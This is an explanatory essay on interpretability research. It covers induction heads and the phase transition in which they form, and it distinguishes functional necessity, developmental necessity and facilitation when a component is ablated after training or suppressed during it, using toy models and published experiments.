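# Developmental and functional necessity in delayed phase transitions

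## Induction heads, abrupt learning and two ways to intervene

A neural network's weights change in many small steps, yet some abilities appear within a short stretch of training. To find out what such an ability depends on, researchers sometimes suppress one part of the network during training and record when the ability appears. It often appears late, and sometimes not at all.

When suppressing part of a network during training delays an ability, there are at least three possible explanations. Under functional necessity, the network needs the part to use the ability, so the ability does not appear until another part takes over. Under developmental necessity, the network needs the part to learn the ability, so learning cannot start until the suppression leaks or ends, or a replacement develops. Under facilitation, the part only makes learning happen earlier, and the network would have learned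 the ability without it. A plot of ability against training time can look much the same in all three cases.

The induction circuit in language models is a good place to try to distinguish developmental from functional necessity. It has few parts, researchers know fairly well what each part does, and it forms abruptly.

### How a transformer moves information between tokens

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position it computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and training lowers the average loss.

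Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ updates it as follows:

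$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the heads add this output, and MLP is a block that transforms each position on its own. Layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a single head usually works in 64 or 128, so one position can carry several pieces of information separately.

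Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. At every position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$ up to and including $t$, and the comparison yields the attention weights:

$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

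The softmax ensures that the weights at each position are positive and sum to 1, and $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights and adds a linear function of the result to the stream at $t$. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, while values determine what information it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, and the induction circuit relies on that separability.

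### The induction circuit on A B C A

In the sequence A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens, a model that has picked up the pattern should predict B next, since B followed A last time. Two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction together.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At each position, it puts nearly all its attention on the position just before and copies that token's identity forward. At position 2, it therefore writes what is in effect "preceded by A" into B's residual stream, in a different subspace from B's own identity.

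The later one is the induction head. At the second A it forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the subspace where the previous-token head wrote, so the query meets a row of marks:

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Match with the query "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

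The head attends to position 2, reads the identity of B there, and raises the logit of B. If B comes next, the same steps lead from B to C, so the circuit can continue a repeated passage of any length. It works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, because it does not depend on which tokens A and B are.

The induction head attends to B based only on the mark, regardless of B's identity, and then copies only B's identity. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term K-composition for this arrangement, in which a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output.

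It also explains why ordinary attention needs two layers. In a one-layer model, each query and key is computed directly from the token at its own position. A head at the second A could match its query against the first A, but from there it can only copy A. To attend to B, it would need a key at B that depends on the token before B, and only a head in an earlier layer can put that information there. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer attention-only models instead combine statistics on which token tends to follow which with "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the present one. These are fixed associations learned in training and include no general rule for repetition.

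The two-layer requirement has exceptions. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a result that one layer can suffice if the hidden dimension grows exponentially, and Olsson and colleagues avoided the requirement by building the one-token shift into the attention computation. Two layers can also divide the work differently from the way just described. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and fetches their position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. This mechanism doesn't use a previous-token head. The role of passing on the previous token's identity is therefore distinct from the particular head that fills it, and some networks may not need that role at all.

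### Measuring an induction head

Since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. The standard test feeds the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeats it. Random tokens rule out help from grammar or common phrases, so the model can predict the second half only from the first. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that such text lies outside the training distribution.

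The prefix-matching score of a head is the average attention it pays, during the repeat, to the token that came right after the current token's previous occurrence. For a sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, the formula in Aoyama and colleagues comes to

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1)$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. With A B C A B C, $n$ is 3, and the second A sits at position 4. Its previous occurrence was at position 1, and the formula picks out the attention from position 4 to position 2, which is B. A perfect induction head scores 1. Details vary between studies: Aoyama and colleagues use 50 tokens shown twice, while Olsson and colleagues use 25 tokens shown four times and average over ten such examples.

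*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that few heads score highly in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. About 3% of the heads, or some thirty, score 0.3 or more, and a few score as high as 0.98.

The prefix-matching score measures only attention, and a head can attend to the right token without copying it. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require the head's output to raise the logit of the attended token. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, on a scale from -1 to 1. On ordinary text, this head helped to translate between English, French and German.

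### The phase transition of 2022

Olsson and colleagues, then at Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training, ranging from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much each model gained from context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. They called this gain in-context learning, though the phrase often refers more narrowly to the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

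The gain stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stopped changing. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in the text. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. The overall loss curve showed a small bump there, even though it averages over every kind of prediction the model makes. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little gain from context.

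An episode like this, in which an ability and its internal mechanism appear abruptly, is called a phase transition or phase change. The term is now used more loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internals, and warn that the two need not shift together. For induction heads, later work on small models has still found them shifting together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a very small model, three of which together make up an induction head, and finds that the growth of the induction head drives the drop in loss.

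The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens applies to Olsson and colleagues' own runs and has not held up as a general rule. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with many combinations of batch size (the number of sequences per update) and context size (the length of each sequence), and found that these two settings predict when induction heads emerge. Model size added nothing significant to the prediction. With $B$ for batch size and $C$ for context size, the number of updates needed is inversely proportional to $B^{0.37}C^{0.62}$, while the number of tokens needed is proportional to $B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. Doubling the batch size should therefore bring the transition about 23% sooner in updates but about 55% later in tokens. The choice of measure also matters, though less. In a sample run from Aoyama and colleagues, the model's accuracy at completing repeats rose slightly later than its prefix-matching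 score. Any statement about onset time, the training step at which an ability first crosses a threshold fixed in advance, therefore needs to specify both the measure and the settings.

In 2022, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reported that induction heads form at the same time as models abruptly get better at using context, but it acknowledged that this timing alone is weak evidence of a causal link. Each model was trained only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. The larger models had only 14 or 15 snapshots, few enough that two changes could easily seem simultaneous. The most interesting concern was that both changes might have a common cause. The network may learn at this point to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible. Induction heads and the gain from context would then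 rise together even if much of the gain came from the other mechanisms.

### Removing a part after training, or during it

To get past coincidence, one has to intervene, and there are two quite different times to do it.

In ablation, the researcher removes one component's contribution from a trained network and runs the network without training it further. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times on their small models, one head and one snapshot at a time, and concluded that induction heads are responsible for almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models.

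How important a head appears depends on the ablation method. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets all later computation change in response. A pattern-preserving ablation also sets the output to zero but keeps all attention weights as they were in the intact network. A previous-token head contributes to induction by influencing where a later head attends. Pattern-preserving ablation leaves that influence in place, so it can make a useful previous-token head look useless.

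Barez and colleagues note that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

Suppression means preventing a component or a role from forming or acting during some or all of training. One way is to hold a head's output at zero from the first step. Another is to leave the heads alone but make the behaviour useless, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does by masking the training loss so that induction never helps to predict the next token.

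Ablating heads after training and suppressing them during training can lead to different conclusions about the same heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer to label an image by finding its match among labelled examples earlier in the sequence. Ablating any one second-layer head in the finished network had almost no effect on accuracy, except for the strongest head, whose removal lowered it by about 1%. They then trained new networks from scratch with only one second-layer head active. Whichever of the eight heads was active, the network reached near-perfect training accuracy, but the phase transition came later. The additional heads therefore sped up learning, although the ablations alone would suggest that most of them were idle. No test on the finished network could have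 revealed this effect, because it occurred during training.

Suppression does not always cause a delay, either. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* allowed only the three quantities that make up the induction head to change during training. The head emerged as it had without this restriction, but slightly sooner.

Clamping is a broader technique that holds selected activations, the numbers passing through the network, at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Singh and colleagues took the idea from optogenetics, a neuroscience method for precisely controlling chosen neurons. Clamping a head's output to zero suppresses it. A head can also be clamped to its ideal behaviour from the first step, for example so that its attention always falls entirely on the previous token. The remaining parts then learn as if that piece of the problem were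 already solved.

They clamped activations rather than weights because transplanted weights can make learning harder in a way that an experimenter could mistake for a property of the circuit. When they gave a new network the first-layer weights of a fully trained one, it learned much faster if both had started from the same random initialisation. Trained networks write the same information into different subspaces, so a second layer that starts from a different initialisation has to learn where to read it.

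### Why checkpoints are not enough

A middle course is to save many checkpoints of a normal run, ablate the same head in each, and plot how the damage grows. Even if the head begins to matter just before the ability appears, this may not show that the head caused the ability.

Ablating the head at each checkpoint doesn't show whether the network needed it to learn the rest of the ability. Each ablation is a real intervention, but it shows only what the head contributes to the network's output at that checkpoint. Nobody trains the ablated copy any further, and the original run continues with the head in place, so the experiment never intervenes on the learning that happens between checkpoints. The plot would look the same if the head made the rest of the ability learnable, or if the head and the ability both depended on some third factor.

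Singh and colleagues make the point with a toy model. Three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for three parts of a circuit, and training adjusts them until their product matches a target made from $a^*$, $b^*$ and $c^*$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives the speed at which gradient descent, the usual training method, moves it:

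$$\frac{da}{dt} = (b^*\!\cdot b)(c^*\!\cdot c)\,a^* - |b|^2|c|^2\,a$$

While $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, so are both terms, and $a$ hardly moves. The same holds for $b$ and $c$ in turn. All three sit on a long plateau and then rise together, which is a phase transition in miniature. Now clamp $b$ and $c$ to their targets from the start. The equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} = |b^*|^2|c^*|^2\,(a^* - a)$$

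and $a$ closes the remaining gap at a constant proportional rate, with no plateau and no jump.

A researcher who has only checkpoints can try to imitate clamping during training by setting $b$ and $c$ to their targets in each checkpoint of the normal run and computing the loss. That curve still shows a plateau and a sudden change, because the $a$ in each checkpoint was learned alongside a weak $b$ and $c$. This makes it look as if the network learns $a$ abruptly, when the abruptness came from the three parts slowing one another's learning. Singh and colleagues found the same mismatch in their transformer, where a part of the circuit formed smoothly under clamping but seemed to form abruptly in the checkpoints.

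Quantities that researchers track across checkpoints in this way are called progress measures, and their large advantage is that they need no new training. Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration, though a clamped network may need fewer iterations. For large language models, the obstacle to retraining is often access more than compute, since developers seldom disclose the training data and outsiders cannot repeat the run.

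## Needed to run, needed to learn, or only needed to learn sooner

A network can lack a component during training, during testing, or both. Ablation removes the component only during testing. Suppression throughout training usually removes it from both, because a component that never formed can't contribute during testing either. The network's performance on the ability is $P(i,j)$, where $i$ is 1 if the component was present during training and 0 if it was absent, and $j$ is defined the same way for testing.

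| | Present at test | Absent at test |
|---|---|---|
| **Present in training** | $P(1,1)$: the ordinary network | $P(1,0)$: ablation after training |
| **Absent in training** | $P(0,1)$: the component supplied only at test | $P(0,0)$: suppression throughout |

"Absent" needs a definition, because a researcher can set a component's output to zero, to its average over ordinary text, or to the value it takes on an unrelated input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally regard zero as unprincipled unless it is the component's default value. The choice has to be the same in every cell, or the cells will differ in more than one way.

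*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for all four cells. The transformers have two layers and about 35,000 parameters. The component is a positional bias, a learnable table of bonuses that makes a head attend more to some relative positions than to others, and a gate can switch it off. In the task, associative recall, the network sees pairs of keys and values and then has to give the value that belongs to one of the keys. With the gate open in both training and testing, accuracy was 0.772. Closing it only for the test cut accuracy to 0.095. Networks trained with the gate closed scored 0.091 with it closed at test and 0.088 with it open. Yang and colleagues describe 0.067 as near chance on this task, so three of the four cells are failures. These four results don't establish that the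 network needs the bias both to learn and to run.

### Three definitions and an onset time

Fix a performance level $c$ that counts as having the ability, and a training budget of $B$ steps.

A component is functionally necessary to a trained network if $P(1,1) \ge c$ and $P(1,0) < c$, meaning that the network has the ability and loses it when the component is removed.

A component is developmentally necessary if training with it produces the ability within $B$ steps, training without it does not, and the component's absence at test does not explain the failure. A researcher can establish the last condition in two ways. If $P(1,0) \ge c$, a network trained with the component still has the ability when the component is removed at test, so its absence at test cannot explain why $P(0,0)$ is low. Otherwise, the researcher has to supply the component at test to a network trained without it, in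 a form the rest of the network can use, and find that $P(0,1)$ is still below $c$.

A component facilitates learning if the ability forms without it within $B$ steps, but later than it forms with it.

These labels describe different comparisons, so more than one can apply to the same component. A network may need a head both to learn and to run. It may also come to depend on a head to run even if that head only sped up its training.

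"Later" requires an onset time. With $m(t)$ for the chosen measure at evaluation $t$, a usable definition is

$$T_{\text{on}} = \min\{\,t : m(t), m(t+1), \dots, m(t+k-1) \ge c\,\}$$

so the measure has to stay above the threshold for $k$ evaluations in a row. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses $c = 0.98$ and $k = 3$ to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get unseen ones right. In one of Xu's runs accuracy first crossed 0.98 at step 900 but did not stay there for three evaluations until step 11,900. Without the requirement to hold, the onset would have come out 13 times too early.

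The delay is $T_{\text{on}}$ with the component suppressed minus $T_{\text{on}}$ without suppression, for the same measure, threshold and test condition. If the suppressed run reaches step $B$ without an onset, we know only that $T_{\text{on}} > B$. Xu's budgets on one of the tasks ranged from 20,000 steps at the highest learning rate to 300,000 at the lowest, so even within a single paper, "did not learn" can refer to quite different amounts of training.

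Xu also reports facilitation as necessity. One intervention removed the part of each update that lay outside the main directions in which a normal run's weights had moved. On a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, networks under this restriction generalised at about step 28,500, against 9,500 to 17,500 for normal runs. On a task of tracking the depth of nested brackets, they generalised at about step 4,500, against about 2,900. The restriction prevented generalisation only in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. Xu concludes that suppression "delays or prevents" grokking on all three tasks and that this establishes necessity, but by the definitions above, the command and bracket results are facilitation. A milder penalty on the same part of the updates did stop networks from learning the command task within the training budget. This is hard to take as proof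 that they needed that part, because they still learned the task when Xu removed it.

A component can also help without changing the onset in successful runs. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes a simulated brain circuit in which one cell type mainly made learning more reliable. It reports that networks that learned without these cells ended up just as accurate. Anyone comparing table cells should therefore report how many runs reached $c$, as well as when they reached it.

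### What circuit researchers usually mean by "necessary"

The standard definitions in interpretability research cover only the top row of the table. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

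Chang and Bergen (2025) refine the scheme in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They test sufficiency by adding a circuit to a minimal subnetwork whose behaviour is already known, and they call a circuit minimal if it contains only parameters relevant to the behaviour. Minimality has to be a separate requirement because the whole model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

None of this concerns how the circuit came about, as Chang and Bergen's own results illustrate. They searched language models for subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the best subnetwork's token-by-token losses correlated at 0.987 with those of true two-token statistics. The same search in an untrained, randomly initialised copy found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.896. The untrained match is worse, and Chang and Bergen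 give other reasons to think that the trained subnetworks matter. Still, a subnetwork can come fairly close to passing a sufficiency test without any training of its weights.

### Why failure under suppression does not show a need for learning

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also stress that ablation leaves open whether a component is necessary during learning. It is natural to respond by suppressing the component throughout training. But if the network then fails, the result is open to the reverse objection:

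1. Suppose the network needs a component to run an ability, in the strong sense that no network this training could produce would have the ability with the component missing at test.
2. A network that trains under suppression, and that someone then tests without the component, has the component missing at test.
3. It will therefore fail, and it would fail even if the component made no difference to how the rest of the network learned.
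4. A result that would be the same whether or not the component mattered for learning is no evidence that it did.
5. To show developmental necessity, one therefore has to separate the component's absence during learning from its absence at test.

In terms of probability, let $F$ be the supposition in premise 1 and $D$ the claim that the component is developmentally necessary. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid F, D) = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid F, \text{not } D) = 1$$

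and observing the failure leaves the odds on $D$ where they were. This holds only once $F$ is given. Someone who starts out unsure about both does learn something from a failure, namely that the network probably needs the component for one purpose or the other, or that the budget was too short. And if ablation has already shown that trained networks manage without the component, $F$ is false and the failure does count in favour of $D$.

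Premise 1 has to require more than functional necessity as defined above. Yang and colleagues also trained their networks on linear regression, where the network sees example inputs and outputs of a random linear function and predicts the next output. Closing the gate on a trained network roughly doubled its error, from 0.0656 to 0.1296, but networks trained with the gate closed from the start reached 0.0722, nearly as good as the original. The trained network relied on the bias, but networks trained without it learned the task another way. Damage under ablation therefore guarantees failure under suppression only where no substitute is available.

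The argument applies to Chen and colleagues' main experiment on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words. Chen and colleagues kept this structure from forming by adding a penalty on attention between such words. After 100,000 training steps, the suppressed models scored 0.67 on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, compared with 0.74 for ordinary models and 0.5 for guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for developing grammatical abilities. But the suppressed models also lacked the structure when they were tested, so their score belongs in the $P(0,0)$ cell. They might have done worse because they couldn't learn grammar without the structure, or because they had learned much of what normally accompanies it but couldn't use it without the structure.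 The drop is also partial, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost.

### Two circuits that differ in only one cell

The three-vector model of Singh and colleagues illustrates the argument. Three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ are trained until their product matches a target made from their ideal values $a^*$, $b^*$ and $c^*$, and no vector moves while either of the others is zero.

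If the component in question, $b$, is held at zero during training, neither $a$ nor $c$ learns anything. Setting $b$ to its ideal value $b^*$ for the test then still leaves the product close to zero, because $a$ and $c$ are still at their initial values.

Now suppose that $a$ and $c$ are also useful for something else, so that the loss has two extra terms:

$$L' = L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}|a^*-a|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}|c^*-c|^2$$

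With $b$ at zero, $a$ now moves at speed $\lambda(a^*-a)$ and reaches $a^*$, and $c$ likewise reaches $c^*$. The product stays zero as long as $b$ does, but setting $b$ to $b^*$ immediately makes the product match the target exactly.

| | Original loss | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| $P(1,1)$ | succeeds | succeeds |
| $P(1,0)$ | fails | fails |
| $P(0,0)$ | fails | fails |
| $P(0,1)$ | fails | succeeds |

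Ablation and suppression throughout give identical results for the two circuits, but $b$ is developmentally necessary only under the original loss. The circuits' results differ only in the cell that researchers rarely measure.

In the original circuit, $b$ is developmentally necessary only because it lets the training signal reach $a$ and $c$, not because it guides them toward a solution they would otherwise miss. Gradient descent adjusts a part only if small changes to that part alter the loss, and when one factor of a product is zero, changing the others has no effect. This still meets the definition, and it may be the most common way to meet it in a real network. A component's developmental necessity can therefore depend on whether its partners are also used for other tasks, which is determined by the training data as much as by the circuit.

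### Arches, early windows and understudies

To build a stone arch, a builder lays the stones over a timber frame, sets the keystone and removes the frame. The finished arch stands without the frame, so $P(1,0)$ is high, and the frame's absence at the end cannot explain why an arch built without one fails. Without the frame, the stones fall before they can support one another, so $P(0,0)$ is low. The frame is therefore developmentally necessary but not functionally necessary. Some networks also have aids that they need in order to learn but not to run.

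An arch needs the abutments that take its sideways thrust both while it is being built and after it is finished. Translation models seem to depend on word knowledge in a similar way. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) reports that these models can learn which words translate which before their attention mechanism has learned anything, but that attention cannot learn if the model is unable to learn these word translations. A trained model plainly still uses them to translate. Researchers need separate evidence that a component is needed for learning and for running, because an ablation and a suppression run would give the same results for a component needed only to run as for one needed for both.

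A component may be needed only during part of training, which a single value of $i$ cannot represent. When Chen and colleagues lifted their penalty after 3,000 steps, the models were at least as good as ordinary ones, with a grammar score of 0.75. With much longer suppression, the usual surge of grammatical attention never came, even after the penalty was lifted. The outcome changed when suppression lasted until around step 6,000, which is about when suppressed models start to learn an alternative strategy. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern for data, where degrading the training examples early on causes permanent deficits that the same degradation does not cause later. Describing such cases requires replacing $i$ with a schedule $s(t)$ that specifies whether the component is present at each step. The component is needed in a window if its absence during that window alone prevents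 the ability from forming by step $B$.

Evidence for a window is easy to misread because removing a component halfway through training disturbs the network. *Cortico-cerebellar networks as decoupling neural interfaces* (2021) simulates a main network that learns with the help of feedback from a second module. Removing the module shortly after learning began did more harm than never including it, because the main network had started to rely on its feedback. Chen and colleagues' result is also hard to interpret, since early freedom may matter for grammatical attention only because it keeps the alternative strategy from getting established first.

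Any definition of necessity is hardest to apply when two components can replace each other. Singh and colleagues' trained network reached about 98% accuracy with every second-layer head off except its strongest induction head, and did about as well with only that head off. Neither the strongest head nor the other heads are necessary by the definition above, but the network needs one or the other.

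Philosophers distinguish two versions of this problem. In overdetermination, several causes operate at once, and any one of them would have been enough. In preemption, one cause operates, and another would have produced the effect if the first had failed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) treats both as ways of classifying factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Mueller argues that standard interpretability methods systematically miss such causes because they change one thing and check whether the output changes.

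The remedy is to apply the definitions to sets of heads. A set is necessary if removing all of its heads destroys the ability, even if removing any single head does not. The number of sets to test doubles with each added head, so eight heads already have 256 subsets. Chang and Bergen face the same difficulty with completeness, which requires a circuit to contain every relevant parameter. A parameter is relevant if changing it matters in some ablated version of the model, and checking every version is usually intractable.

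Preemption is especially likely during training. Once one head has solved the task, the loss provides little gradient to train the others to do it. If a researcher suppresses that head, another may learn the same job more slowly. The suppressed head then counts as a facilitator, even though the network may need some head to do that job.

### Necessary given what?

Nothing in a neural network is necessary in itself, because some other architecture, data set or amount of training could always make up for its absence. Yang and colleagues' results illustrate most of this. When trained without the bias, the same kind of network fails on associative recall but learns linear regression. More capacity made no difference to associative recall, where a network of about 265,000 parameters scored 0.102 after training without the bias. But these runs lasted 3,600 steps, and it is unknown whether the networks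 would have learned in ten times as many. The need for the bias at test also depended on training, since networks that Yang and colleagues gradually weaned off it kept an accuracy of 0.734 without it.

A claim of necessity can be useful even if it holds only under certain conditions. For example, fire needs oxygen only given the fuels and conditions people usually have in mind, but the claim is still useful. Anyone who claims that a network needs a component should therefore state the architecture, the data, the training budget, and the alternatives left open to the network. Instead of "The network cannot learn the task without the component", they should write "The network did not learn the task in 3,600 steps without the component, when every other component was free to adapt".

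Showing that a network *could* do the task without a component also doesn't settle whether training will find a way to do so. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* includes a toy task that a single attention head can express, but that networks learn better when they combine several heads with different starting points. Proving that a one-head solution exists would not show how long gradient descent takes to find it.

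Dependence also doesn't always carry through a chain of causes when alternatives are open. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of it. The hiker survives because of ducking, but not because of the boulder. Likewise, a particular induction head might form only because a particular previous-token head had formed, and the finished network might depend on that induction head. The ability could still be independent of that previous-token head if the network would have formed a different circuit without it.

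### A head or the job it does

A claim that a network needs something can be about a component or a role, and this determines what counts as an alternative. Evidence that the network doesn't need head 5, for example, may not count against the claim that it needs something to pass on the previous token's identity. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in the first layer of their network, each of which was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Ablating one of the three reveals little about whether the network needs the role, because the other two still fill it.

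Claims about particular heads also generalize poorly. In three of Yang and colleagues' runs that differed only in their random seed, a different second-layer head ended up with the most attention on the correct answer each time. In all three, that attention first passed the researchers' threshold at step 1,500. A claim about the role these heads play could therefore hold for every run, even though a claim about any one of the heads would be true of only one. Barez and colleagues note that even within one run, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists.

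If a network needs a particular head, it needs at least one of the things that head does. But different heads may be able to fill the same role, so a network can need the role without needing any particular head. To test whether it needs the role, a researcher therefore has to block every way the network could fill it, for instance by preventing all heads from attending to the previous token.

Broad suppression of this sort can mislead in two ways. If it is incomplete, for example because a pair of heads can supply the same information indirectly, the ability could still form, and a necessary role would look unnecessary. Suppression broad enough to prevent this will probably also remove information the network uses for other predictions. The previous token helps to predict common phrases as well as repeats, and a network that is generally worse at language may be slow to learn induction for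 that reason alone.

### Why a component that never formed cannot simply be put back

The argument about suppression seems to suggest that we could easily measure $P(0,1)$ by suppressing the component during training and supplying it at test. This makes sense for a timber frame or a fixed piece of machinery, but it's unclear what "supplying" means for a component that has to learn its job.

Yang and colleagues trained networks with the gate closed and tested them with it open, and the networks scored 0.088. The gate multiplies the table of positional bonuses, so closing it during training also blocked gradients from reaching the table. Opening it at test therefore added an untrained table, and we can't tell from the low score whether the rest of the network could have used a good one.

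A researcher could instead transplant the component from a network that trained normally, but two networks may store the same information in different subspaces. Barez and colleagues note that even between checkpoints of a single run, a feature found in one does not automatically have a counterpart in the other. Nothing in training pushed the rest of the suppressed network to read from the subspace where the transplanted head writes. The toy model avoids this problem only because its extra terms fix $a$ and $c$ at the values that fit $b^*$.

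An attention head's pattern is easier to supply than its output. "Attend to the previous token" means the same in every network, so a researcher can impose that pattern without knowing the network's internal coordinates. But what the head copies, and where it writes that information, must still suit the later layers.

The experiment is more informative if performance is high as soon as the component returns. In that case, the rest of the network learned its share without the component, so the component was not developmentally necessary. If performance is low, the rest of the network may have failed to learn, or it may have learned nearly everything except how to read the component's output. A release run lifts the suppression and continues training, so the network can learn to read that output. But it can also learn everything else during the run, so how to interpret the result depends on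 how quickly the ability appears after release.

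## What a delay can and cannot show

Very different events inside a network can produce the same delay. A model with two parameters is small enough to show this exactly, because a short calculation gives every onset time.

### A network with two weights

The network multiplies two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and training should bring their product to 1. They could stand for two attention heads in successive layers, each useless without the other. The loss is

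$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

and the network counts as having the ability once $ab$ reaches 0.5. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

At a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of $t$ is about 1,000 training steps. The factor $1-ab$ is the remaining error. $a$ and $b$ each change at a rate proportional to the other, so both change very slowly while they are small.

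Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived these equations for a linear network with one hidden layer, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the connections into and out of that layer for a single association in the data. If $a$ and $b$ start equal they stay equal, and the product $u = ab$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(1-u) = 2u(1-u)$$

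Integrating from the starting value $u_0$ gives the time at which the product reaches $u$:

$$t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{u\,(1-u_0)}{u_0\,(1-u)}$$

With $a = b = 0.01$ at the start, $u_0$ is 0.0001, and the product reaches 0.5 at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9999 \approx 4.61$.

The loss is on a plateau for most of that time. At $t = 2.3$ each number has grown tenfold, to about 0.1, but the product is still only 0.01 and the loss has fallen by 2%.

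The table lists what happens to the onset when a researcher interferes.

| Change to training | Onset of the ability |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.61 |
| $b$ fixed at 1 | 0.68 |
| $b$'s output held at zero until $t=3$ | 7.61 |
| $b$ replaced by a substitute that starts at zero | 5.30 |
| Outside help until $t=2$ | 2.53 |
| Outside help until training converges, then removed for the test | none: $ab = 0.22$ |

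### Supplying, silencing and replacing a part

With $b$ fixed at 1, the equation for $a$ becomes $da/dt = 1-a$. Its solution is $a = 1 - 0.99e^{-t}$, which passes 0.5 at $t = \ln 1.98 \approx 0.68$. There is no plateau, and $a$ moves fastest at the start. So a long plateau does not mean any single part is hard to learn. In this model, about 85% of the ordinary onset time comes from the two parts slowing each other down.

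Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, ran the corresponding experiment on a one-layer transformer that learns to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. They copied the attention map from a trained network, fixed it, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The plateau disappeared. When they instead fixed the MLP or the embeddings at their trained values, a long plateau remained. Supplying a part therefore tests whether that part is the bottleneck but not whether the network needs it, since a network may well need its MLP and still learn no faster when given a trained one.

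Suppose next that a researcher holds $b$'s output at zero until $t = 3$. Neither number receives a gradient until then, so both are still 0.01 at release. The onset comes 4.61 later, at 7.61. The delay equals the length of the suppression because neither number changed during it. If some other task had meanwhile trained $a$ to 1 and kept it there, the onset would have come only 0.68 after release. The time from release to onset, unlike the onset time alone, therefore carries information about how much the rest of the network learned during the suppression.

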